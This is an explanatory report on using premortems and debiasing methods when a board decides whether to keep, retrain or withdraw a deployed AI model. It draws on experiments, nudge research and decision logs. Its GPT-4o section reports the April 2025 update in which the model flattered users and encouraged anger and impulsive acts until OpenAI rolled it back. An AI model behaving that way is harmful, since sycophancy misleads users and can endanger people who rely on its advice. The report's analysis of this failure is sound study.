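1. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every possible reason, including those they would normally think it impolitic to mention.
3. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one new reason, until the group has recorded them all.
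4. The project manager reviews the list afterwards and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

One of Klein's examples concerned software for military planners. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers already had a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. The team adopted it, and the project went well.

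Klein, a cognitive psychologist, thinks many people keep quiet in planning meetings because it does not feel safe to object. In a premortem the leader has asked for faults, so finding one is a sign of competence. McDermott (2023), writing for the research organisation MITRE, recalled a class in which Klein showed the participants the agenda and asked for comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events.

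Assuming failure is also meant to make people think more concretely, because they have to find a chain of events that leads to disaster. People who ask only what might go wrong often still expect the plan to work, so they look only for small problems.

EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017) sets out some rules that contractors at US nuclear sites have added to the premortem. Nobody may talk during the writing, which can last 20 minutes. The team may include a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project. After the reading, the whole group works out a response to each risk.

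### Why the usual premortem could favour doing nothing

Teams normally run a premortem on something they propose to do. If a deployed model has a fault, the proposal is to retrain or withdraw it, so the team would list the ways that retraining or withdrawal could go wrong, but not the ways that leaving the model alone could.

In the running example, keeping the model has an expected harm of 4 units and replacing it costs 3, so the board should replace it. Suppose a premortem on replacement uncovers risks that raise its cost to 4.5. Even an unbiased board would then keep the model. But a premortem on keeping the model might have uncovered another 2 units of harm, raising the total to 6, and the board would then have replaced it.

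Omission bias would magnify the imbalance, because a board with k = 2 counts the extra 1.5 units as 3. The remedy is a two-sided premortem, in which the team spends equal time imagining the failure of each option, including leaving the model alone. This makes the estimates fairer but does not change k. Even with both lists complete, a board with k = 2 compares 6 for keeping the model with 2 × 4.5 = 9 for changing it and still keeps it, so the board may also need a forced choice.

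No published experiment seems to have tested whether an ordinary premortem strengthens omission bias, or whether a two-sided one weakens it. Both claims are inferences from how the exercise works. Two-sided premortems do have precedents. ShadowBox's *The Power of Pre-mortems*, a course that Klein teaches, includes a "Double-Barreled" version for "balancing risk and inaction". EFCOG recommends premortems for comparing alternatives as well as for projects already under way.

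Koller and Lovallo would hold the premortem later, after the decision to go ahead, and intend it to reduce a project's risks, not to reopen the decision. People can then raise concerns without seeming to attack the project. A board that holds a premortem before voting loses some of this protection, since a director who wants to keep the model has a motive to pad the list of reasons against retraining. Requiring every director to write reasons for every option would help a little. So would following Koller and Lovallo's advice that neither the chief executive nor the project's champion should run the session. For a deployed model, that rules out the head of the product team.

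### Giving each option the same chance to fail

Suppose a board is choosing between keeping, retraining and withdrawing a model. The leader could read out three sentences, with ten minutes of silent writing after each:

- "It is December 2027. We decided to keep the model as it was, and people suffered serious harm."
- "It is December 2027. We decided to retrain the model, and people suffered serious harm."
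- "It is December 2027. We decided to withdraw the model, and people suffered serious harm."

The shared date makes everyone compare harm over the same period. The first sentence also describes keeping the model as a decision, which makes it harder to treat as not deciding. People may still struggle to picture that decision failing, since it involves no launch that could go wrong and no change that could break a customer's software. To help, the leader can ask who suffered the harm, when the company first had signs of it and why nobody acted.

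Half the group should start with keeping the model and half with changing it, because the reasons people think of first can keep them from thinking of others. The board should also spend equal time on remedies for each option's failures. If it works out how to prevent only the failures of the option it prefers, that option will look safest whatever its merits.

The option with the longer list of possible failures is not necessarily riskier. Staff know the present model best, so they may find many small faults in it, or they may have stopped noticing them. Someone should remove duplicates and then estimate the chance and size of each failure, using comparable past cases where they exist. For example, twelve possible failures from retraining might add up to 1.2 units of expected harm, while four from keeping the model might add up to 3.

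Retraining a model might harm it, but so might keeping it in service, so the premortems on both options should list possible harm to the model. A premortem on retraining alone would record only the harm from retraining.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, which OpenAI later described in unusual detail, offers a real decision for practising a premortem. The update combined several changes, including some meant to improve the model's use of memory and recent data. It was also trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

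Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). It had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later said this was "the wrong call".

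The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid new faults.

The table gives short, invented premortems for three options. OpenAI had the first option before the launch and the other two on the Sunday. The last column compares each imagined failure with what the company's account suggests it could have known when it chose.

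| Option | Imagined reason for failure | Foreseeable without hindsight? |
|---|---|---|
| Release the update | "It flatters people. They liked that, and we never tested for it." | Yes. Staff had discussed the risk and knew which tests they had. |
| Release the update | "Training on ratings weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check." | Partly. Staff knew the ratings were a new signal, but traced this effect only afterwards. |
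| Release the update | "People in distress relied on its advice." | Partly. Researchers were studying emotional reliance, but personal advice was not yet a main focus. |
| Keep it in service | "It went on encouraging anger and impulsive acts while we worked on a fix." | Yes, by Sunday. |
| Keep it in service | "The new instructions reduced the flattery but did not cure it." | Yes. Instructions leave the training unchanged. |
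| Roll it back | "We rushed the switch and broke ChatGPT." | Yes. OpenAI took a day over it for this reason. |
| Roll it back | "Users lost the update's real improvements." | Yes. Staff knew what the update was for. |
| Roll it back | "The earlier version flattered people too." | Yes. Staff had already discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o. |

OpenAI could also have foreseen the first failure from its published rules for its models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the rules had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy.

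But anyone writing these lists today knows which failure happened. A team in April 2025 might have listed twenty worries and put flattery near the bottom. Some of OpenAI's testers were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. A premortem also could not have supplied the missing evidence, and at most might have turned a vague doubt into something to test. For example, "it feels slightly off" is hard to weigh against good test results, but staff could have restated it as "it agrees with people who are wrong" and checked that by giving the old and new versions the same mistaken statements.

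A two-sided premortem before the launch would also have covered the option of holding the update back. The imagined failure for that option might have been "We delayed an improvement that users liked because of a hunch." A delay long enough to test for sycophancy would probably have done users little harm. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI, so even a fault that affected few conversations could reach many people. OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user tests look good.

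OpenAI's error here looks like overconfidence in a new plan, which an ordinary premortem is designed to reduce. Omission bias does not explain it, because OpenAI released the update when the default was to leave it unreleased, then acted again within days of the launch. A premortem on keeping would matter more for a moderate fault that the public had not noticed, in a model with no earlier version to return to.

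### What experiments have measured

Klein wrote that imagining an event as having already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%. The figure comes from an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). According to *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, people who imagined an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined it as possible. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones may have been far-fetched.

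Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five methods. Imagining that the plan had failed, as in a premortem, lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then wrote solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. A board therefore has reason to record its estimates before and after it discusses remedies, since a rise in confidence may reflect improvements to the plan or just relief at having an answer.

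In a later experiment, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, gave 53 students a university's plan to make everyone change their email passwords within five days of a security breach. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did a premortem alone and those who did one in a group, but a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

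Lowering people's confidence helps only if they were too confident. The directors of a company with a faulty model may already underrate the case for retraining it. These results are a reason to worry that a premortem on retraining, without one on keeping the model as it is, could make them underrate that case even more.

Few experiments have measured whether premortems improve a team's performance. In one, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises, using a premortem for three and a standard military method of checking plans for the other three. Teams committed fewer fouls and were less likely to fixate on one approach when they used the premortem, and they took no longer to plan or carry out the task. The exercises were short physical challenges with clear rules, so the result may not carry over to a board's decision about a model.

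Much of a premortem's benefit may come simply from thinking about failure. When 72 people assessed their own group's plan for an engineering task, those who did a premortem listed about as many reasons for failure and solutions as those who imagined a worst case. When 82 people assessed an unfamiliar plan in another experiment, those who did a premortem listed more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods led people to different kinds of reasons.

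The best evidence on the quality of the reasons comes from Gallop and colleagues (2016), who compared premortems with brainstorming. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Senior academics scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

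The premortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at finding "black swans", rare and serious problems that had arisen unexpectedly in the real project on which the exercise was based. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation on the same comparison, reports that the premortem did better in three of its hypothesis tests. The sample was small, since the 101 participants formed only about 17 to 25 teams. But the participants were professionals, and their task was more like a technical review of a model than a student exercise is.

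*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) found a side effect of premortems. Across a pilot and three main studies, 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined doing badly and explained why. Depending on the study, others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no such exercise.

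The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did one were more likely to blame the failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, rather than on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to act to improve their results, such as by doing research or revising a prediction.

These people were working alone on their own performance, so a team that discusses its reasons aloud might catch some of the excuses. But a product team asked why keeping a model had failed could easily make similar ones, such as blaming malicious users or hostile journalists. The leader could ask the team to add to each reason something the company could have done. "Malicious users found a jailbreak" would become "Malicious users found a jailbreak, and we had stopped testing for new ones." Nobody seems to have tested this addition.

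### Premortems in working organisations

The largest set of real premortems comes from Savannah River, a US nuclear site. EFCOG reviewed 39 premortems held there over almost eight years. Each typically took about three hours, and together they identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per premortem. Of 425 risks that projects later carried into their official registers, 313 (74%) had come from a premortem. Later reviews, which went through each project activity by activity, found the rest.

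This shows that a premortem can quickly identify risks that project managers take seriously. It does not show that premortems find more risks than other methods, because the premortem came first and the later reviews could add only what it had missed. EFCOG's figures have no control group and do not show which risks came true.

In a more recent study, finding risks did not lead to much change. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed 68 people in ten teams during a year-long project. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways to deal with them. One common reason was that the game was too complex, but few teams scaled back their designs because they preferred adding a remedy to giving something up.

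A board running a premortem on keeping a model might answer every imagined failure with more monitoring, another filter or a warning to users, and end the meeting with the model still in service and a longer list of tasks. To prevent this, the board can agree beforehand how much total expected harm would lead it to withdraw the model. It can also count a remedy only if someone has the staff to deliver it and a date for doing so.

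Other recent work bears only indirectly on the two-sided premortem. *Tackling upcoming projects* (Schollaert, Mertens and colleagues, 2023) tested an "event preview", in which a team discusses what could help as well as what could hinder it. In an experiment with 119 teams of three solving puzzles, the exercise showed promise for both performance and communication. The comparison teams did no exercise, so the study cannot show whether a balanced discussion works better than a premortem. The preview also covers success and failure within one plan, whereas a board needs to compare how different plans could fail.

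Staff might ask a language model to write the premortems. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested a related ability by asking models to predict the factual questions on which their repeated forecasts would disagree. The study identified the actual questions from many forecasts of each of 59 basketball games and 15 other events. For the 15 events, it used 11 prompts to ask for the predictions, including a two-sided premortem in which the model imagined that its forecast had proved too high and then too low.

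The predicted questions matched the real disagreements less often than a random shuffle would have. The researchers pooled the answers to all 11 prompts, so the two-sided premortem may have done better or worse than the other prompts. They also measured what makes a model's own forecasts differ from each other, which may differ from what goes wrong in the world. Even so, a single list from a model is a poor substitute for the exercise. Staff would do better to have the model analyse the decision several times in separate conversations and look for where its answers differ, much as Klein has people write alone before comparing notes.

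The field studies all concern starting or building something. In *How will the Rural Transitions Nurse Program fail?*, Gilmartin, Lippman and colleagues used written premortems to find obstacles to a new nursing programme at five US veterans' facilities. *Implementation of the Acute Inpatient Medicine—High Reliability, Learning Environment, and Workforce Development*, a plan for work in rural veterans' hospitals, also schedules premortems before a programme begins. No published study seems to have followed premortems on real decisions to stop something, such as withdrawing a product or ending a treatment.

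Decisions to stop may well be different. A company hears complaints when it launches a product that fails, but when it withdraws one that people needed, they go elsewhere and it may never hear what happened to them. Its staff therefore have less experience to draw on when they imagine that failure. A developer that reviews many models could begin to gather evidence by having directors record a private vote before and after each premortem, and by choosing at random which option they consider first. After enough reviews, the records would show whether imagining that keeping a model has failed changes votes. To learn whether the changed votes were better, the developer would also have to find out what happened to the users of the models it withdrew.

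## Whether debiasing works inside organisations

Until developers keep records like these, they have to judge a technique by its results elsewhere. Publication bias tends to inflate those results, and research on nudges shows how large the distortion can be. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that forbids nothing and barely changes people's incentives.

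### Nudges in journals and in government

DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared nudge trials from academic journals with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two US "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural research to public services. The units recorded every trial, including the failures, so their results show what nudges achieve without selecting the best ones. The sample sizes below come from an earlier draft, DellaVigna and Linos (2020).

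| | Journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in the share of people taking the desired action | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Rise relative to people who got no nudge | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Median number of people who received each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication made worse by low statistical power. Power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. Most of the remaining gap came from differences between the nudges. For example, the journal trials used more face-to-face contact, while the units mostly sent letters and emails. The 2020 draft calculated that selective publication could explain the whole gap, so the 70% depends partly on the statistical model.

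Low statistical power inflates published results because a small trial gets noticed only if it overestimates the effect. A trial that can reliably detect an effect of 6.3 points has a standard error (its typical chance error) of about 2.25 points, so its result is statistically significant only above about 4.4 points. If the true effect is 1.4 points, the trial reaches significance only when chance inflates its estimate to at least three times that size. A typical nudge-unit trial reaches significance at about 0.6 points, so it can report an effect of 1.4 points without overstating it.

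Several of the premortem experiments had fewer than 100 participants, so a developer should expect the technique to have a smaller effect than it did in those studies. The 1.4-point average effect that DellaVigna and Linos found is weak evidence about sunset dates, however, because sunset dates change the default. DellaVigna and Linos left changes of default out of their main analysis and noted that these tend to have larger effects than other nudges.

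A small effect can be worth having when a city sends a million letters, since 1.4% of a million is 14,000 people. A board makes far fewer decisions. If an exercise changed the board's vote in 1.4% of reviews, and the board held four reviews a year, the first change would take about 18 years on average.

### What organisations do with a successful test

To work inside an organisation, a technique has to stay in use after its trial ends. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, traced what happened to nudges that 30 US cities had tested in 73 trials. The cities went on to use only 27% of the nudges, even though city staff had helped to design them and most were cheap.

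The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. They adopted 30% of the nudges that had clearly worked, 25% of those with a positive but uncertain result, and 25% of those that seemed to have made things worse. Adoption depended much more on whether the city had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. Cities adopted 14 of 21 nudges (67%) that modified an existing message, but only 6 of 52 (12%) that needed a new one.

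DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. A city that already sends a tax letter has staff and a timetable for it, so changing the wording takes little effort. When a trial creates a new letter, nobody has the job of sending it again. The cities that dropped new messages usually sent nothing afterwards. If cities had kept every effective nudge, the outcomes they wanted would have improved by an average of 2.70 points, three times the 0.89 points they achieved.

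A developer could add the question "Would we release this model today?" to a checklist that engineers already complete, instead of creating a committee to ask it. It should also assign the task to a job role rather than a named employee. Cities adopted 33% of nudges when the employee who had worked on the trial was still there, and 19% when that person had left. City employees surveyed by DellaVigna and colleagues said that priority from senior decision-makers would help more than money, training or extra staff, and rated stronger evidence and reminders as the least helpful.

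### Training people to recognise bias

Training is easy to repeat and can reach everyone who might sit on a review. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested half-hour videos and hour-long computer games on six biases. The games let people make biased choices, then gave them personal feedback and practice. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by at least 19% both times. But the tests were questionnaires, and the participants knew they had just had training.

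Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested the training games without a reminder. At a French business school, 290 graduate students worked on a case in an ordinary class, some before and some after playing one of the games. Nobody told them that the game and the case were connected. In the case, which was based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, each student had to decide whether a motor-racing team should race or withdraw. Withdrawing had a definite cost, but the engine was almost sure to fail in the cold. Students could see that the engine would probably fail only by comparing two graphs.

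Of the students without the training, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of those who had it. That is a relative reduction of 19%, the figure in the journal's current abstract, although an early printing gave 29%. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 24 percentage points.

Students chose their own training dates rather than being assigned them at random, so more careful students might have signed up early. Among students who trained within three days of the case, before or after, the gap was wider (48.0% against 72.7%), which makes that explanation less likely. The result is encouraging for boards, since the better choice was to pull out of something already under way. Yet most of the students with training still chose to race, and they were deciding alone about an imaginary team.

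That was the only study of transfer to realistic behaviour that Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) found in their review, *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*. They found 12 studies, including this one, that measured whether the effects of training lasted at least two weeks. Most reported lasting effects, but none followed people for a year. The 14 biases in these studies did not include omission bias or status quo bias. Korteling and colleagues suspect that people may learn a trick for one kind of problem without changing how they think in general, and they found "insufficient evidence" that training helps substantially in real life.

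*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with students. Training reduced bias slightly on average (g = 0.26), so a random trained student would be less biased than a random untrained student about 57 times in 100. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of flawed results, and Swaryandini and colleagues could not tell whether training improved real decisions.

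Debiasing training can help professionals too, at least on the day they receive it. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, gave more than half of one European country's national risk analysts about 40 minutes of training. The analysts became less likely to look only for evidence that supported their beliefs, but they still gave biased answers to at least a third of the questions. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice. One experiment in Korteling and colleagues' review found that practice alone reduced bias.

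Research on race and gender bias also warns against relying on training. *What reduces implicit bias in high stakes professional judgement*, the security research centre CREST's synthesis of 38 studies, reports that anti-bias training may raise awareness but does not consistently make decisions fairer. Organisations like such training partly because it is easy to deploy and signals good intentions. A developer could make the same mistake by sending its directors on a course without changing its review process.

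There is more advice than evidence on countering status quo bias itself. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) recommends imagining how one would rank the options if none were already in place. This is close to the release question, but the guide's appendix on biases gives no field results for the technique.

### Changing the process instead of the people

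The best-known evidence on decision processes is a survey of 1,048 business decisions that Dan Lovallo and the consultant Olivier Sibony published in *McKinsey Quarterly* in 2010. Managers reported how they made each decision and how well it turned out. Process quality, including whether people discussed uncertainties and heard opposing views, explained about six times as much of the variation in results as the amount and detail of the analysis.

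The main weakness is that the managers already knew how their acquisitions had turned out, so they may remember the debate as frank if the acquisition succeeded and rushed if it failed. Well-run companies may also have both better meetings and better results, without the meetings causing the results. A developer can avoid the memory problem by having directors rate each review on the day it happens, before anyone knows how the model will behave afterwards.

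Experiments avoid both problems, but few test conditions like those of a board meeting. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviewed 100 experiments from 1986 to 2022. Of these, 32 tested debiasing, 62 tested choice architecture and 6 combined them. None compared the two approaches directly, so this research doesn't show which works better. Only two of the 100 experiments studied groups. Researchers ran 22 of the 62 choice architecture experiments in the field, but only 5 of the 32 debiasing experiments.

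Fasolo and colleagues suggested when debiasing or choice architecture should suit an organisation better. Their suggestions are proposals for future research, based on where each approach has worked so far.

| Circumstances | Probably better suited |
|---|---|
| Nobody yet knows which option is best | Debiasing |
| The decision is complex, unusual or very uncertain | Debiasing |
| People disagree about the goal, or distrust whoever sets the default | Debiasing |
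| The same simple decision recurs in stable conditions | Choice architecture |
| Decision-makers have little time or attention to spare | Choice architecture |
| Staff turnover is high | Choice architecture |

Switching off little-used versions of a model belongs in the lower half of the table, and withdrawing a major model belongs mostly in the upper half. Directors are also often short of time, so the decision to withdraw a major model may need both approaches. A sunset date can guarantee that the board votes, and the exercises can help it vote well. But combining methods does not always help. In one experiment that Fasolo and colleagues reviewed, adding training to a change in how people chose a health plan brought no extra benefit.

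### Why boards differ from people in experiments

A majority vote can magnify individual errors. Suppose nine directors voted independently on the racing case, each as likely to choose wrongly as the French students. A majority would choose to race about 93% of the time without training and 71% with it. Training would lower the group's error rate by 22 percentage points, compared with 13 for each member, but the group would still be wrong more often than a single member because each member is more likely to be wrong than right. Real directors also influence one another. If the chair speaks first, the nine votes may reflect little more than one opinion, so directors should write down their views before the discussion.

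Incentives can help or harm. Morewedge and colleagues describe Israeli nurseries that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections became more common, apparently because parents treated the fine as a price. A company that charges product teams for overdue safety reviews could get the same result if the charge is small compared with a model's revenue. Larger rewards don't reliably correct bias either, because people who don't know how they are biased may try harder with the wrong method and make the bias worse.

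Accountability carries a similar risk. A director who expects to defend a vote may examine the evidence more closely, or may just collect arguments for the option that is easiest to defend. Judging directors only by results encourages them to avoid visible failures, and the harm from leaving a model alone is often less visible than the harm from a botched update. A board can instead judge its members by the quality of their reasons, which it can assess before the results are known.

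Outside an experiment, people can also choose when to use a technique. Suppose a product team tries four exercises, each with a 20% chance of wrongly supporting renewal, and presents whichever result it likes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one exercise wrongly supports renewal is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The board can prevent this form of selective publication by choosing the exercises before the review begins and asking to see every result.

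### Anthropic's commitment to pause

An organisation can also rewrite a rule that has become burdensome. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, set out safety measures for increasingly capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. In effect, this condition made pausing the default.

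Version 3.0 dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

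The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* has sections on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In its announcement, Anthropic described some of the new measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken a promise, and that some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. A personal post by someone at Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had already argued that the company had always been free to revise the policy. Earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post conceded that readers could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise.

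Anthropic's argument could be right. Suppose a pause would prevent 4 units of harm from the company's own models. The pause would leave the world 1 unit worse off if less careful rivals then did 5 units more harm than they otherwise would, but 2 units better off if they did only 2 units more. Whether a pause would help therefore depends on a forecast of what rivals would do, and the company making that forecast earns more if it doesn't pause. That is a good reason to have someone else check the forecast, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

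The pause commitment concerned new models, and omission bias does not explain its removal. But a sunset date for a deployed model has the same weakness, because a board that can set the date can also cancel it, probably when renewal is hardest to justify and revenue is most at stake. A developer could apply changes to its rules only to models it deploys afterwards. It could also name the exceptions at launch, in terms that outsiders can verify, as Microsoft did for its US government cloud. The developer still needs some way to change a rule, because circumstances may make the rule harmful.

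### Keeping a log and scoring forecasts

A company does not have to wait for better research before it checks its own reviews. DellaVigna and colleagues spent a year contacting city departments because nobody had recorded which nudges the cities had kept. A developer can avoid that by logging each review as it happens, whether the board renews, retrains or withdraws the model. The log should include:

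- the default, and any change to it since the last review
- each director's estimates of the harm from keeping the model and the cost of acting, written before the discussion
- the exercises the board planned, the ones it carried out and every result
- the decision, the reason for it and the person who signed it
- the finding that would have led to the opposite decision

Someone outside the product team should read the entries together once a year. One renewal "while we gather more evidence" may be sensible, but five in a row for the same reason suggest that nobody is gathering it. That person can also check whether directors skip exercises more often before renewals than before withdrawals.

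Organisations can score the estimates in the log once they know the results. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between a forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose engineers give every update a 2% chance of causing a serious fault, and 4 of 50 updates cause one. Their average score is 0.077. A forecast of 8% every time would have scored 0.074, which is only slightly better, even though the engineers' forecasts were a quarter of the actual rate.

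When faults are rare, comparing the expected and actual totals is more informative. Fifty forecasts of 2% give an expected total of one fault, but four occurred. If the forecasts had been right, the chance of four or more faults would have been only about 2%, so the forecasts were probably too low.

Staff can score only the forecasts about the option the board chose. If the board keeps a model, they can find out how much harm it did, but not what retraining would have done. After a withdrawal, they cannot see the harm the old model would have caused. A board that nearly always keeps its models will therefore learn little about whether its fears of changing them are justified.

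### Giving reviewers opposite defaults

An experiment can test those fears more directly. Staff can check a language model's advice by changing only the default, and they can test people the same way if each reviewer sees just one version. The company randomly assigns each reviewer a case file in which the model either stays in service unless they withdraw it or leaves service unless they renew it. The reviewers work separately and do not know that another version exists. If the default has no influence, about the same share of each group should end up keeping the model.

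The difficulty is finding enough reviewers. When opinion is fairly evenly divided, the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

2.8 × √(0.5/n)

Here n is the number of reviewers who read each version.

| Reviewers per version | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|
| 20 | 44 points |
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
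| 200 | 14 points |

With 20 reviewers per version, the test reliably detects only a very large bias, such as 72% of reviewers keeping the model under one default and 28% under the other. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, people chose an option 17 percentage points more often when it was the status quo. The test would detect a difference of that size only about 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 136 reviewers per version.

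Suppose 14 of 20 reviewers keep a model when the default is to keep it, and 9 of 20 keep it when the default is to withdraw it. The gap is 25 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 points in the opposite direction to 55 points in this one. The company should not conclude from this result either that its process is biased or that it is sound.

A company can collect more data from the same reviewers by giving each of them several cases. If 40 reviewers each judge eight different models, four under each default, the company has 160 answers per version and could detect a difference of about 16 points. That figure assumes the answers are independent, which is only roughly true when each person gives eight. No reviewer should see the same case twice, because they would then notice that the default had changed.

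A better question helps even more. Instead of asking for a yes or no, the company can ask for the highest expected harm at which the reviewer would still keep the model. A reviewer with omission weight k should answer kC when the model stays by default and C/k when it leaves by default. Dividing the first answer by the second gives k², so:

k = √(limit when the model stays ÷ limit when it leaves)

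If the typical answers are 6 and 1.5 units, k is √(6/1.5) = 2. The cost of acting, C, cancels out, so the company can estimate the bias even if nobody agrees on that cost. A general preference for the current model would also cancel out if it raised both limits in the same proportion.

This version could work with 20 reviewers per default. If about two-thirds of the answers in each group fall within a factor of 1.65 of the typical answer, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a k of about 1.25. If the answers are more scattered, with two-thirds falling within a factor of 2.7, it has the same chance of detecting a k of about 1.56. Reviewers who would accept no harm at all need to be counted separately.

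The reviewers know that their answers will not switch anything off, so they may be bolder than a real board. Disguised past cases, with the original evidence and a deadline, would make the exercise more realistic. Passing the test also wouldn't show that the decisions are good. If 95% of reviewers kept a dangerous model under both defaults, the company would find no effect of the default, but it might still have a commercial bias or bad estimates of harm.

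Few companies have 272 people qualified to review a model, but a regulator could run the yes-or-no test across the industry, using the same case files at every company and outside reviewers for comparison. If seven developers each supplied 20 reviewers per version, each version would have 140 reviewers. That would be enough to detect a difference of 17 percentage points across the group, but not to identify the most biased developer.
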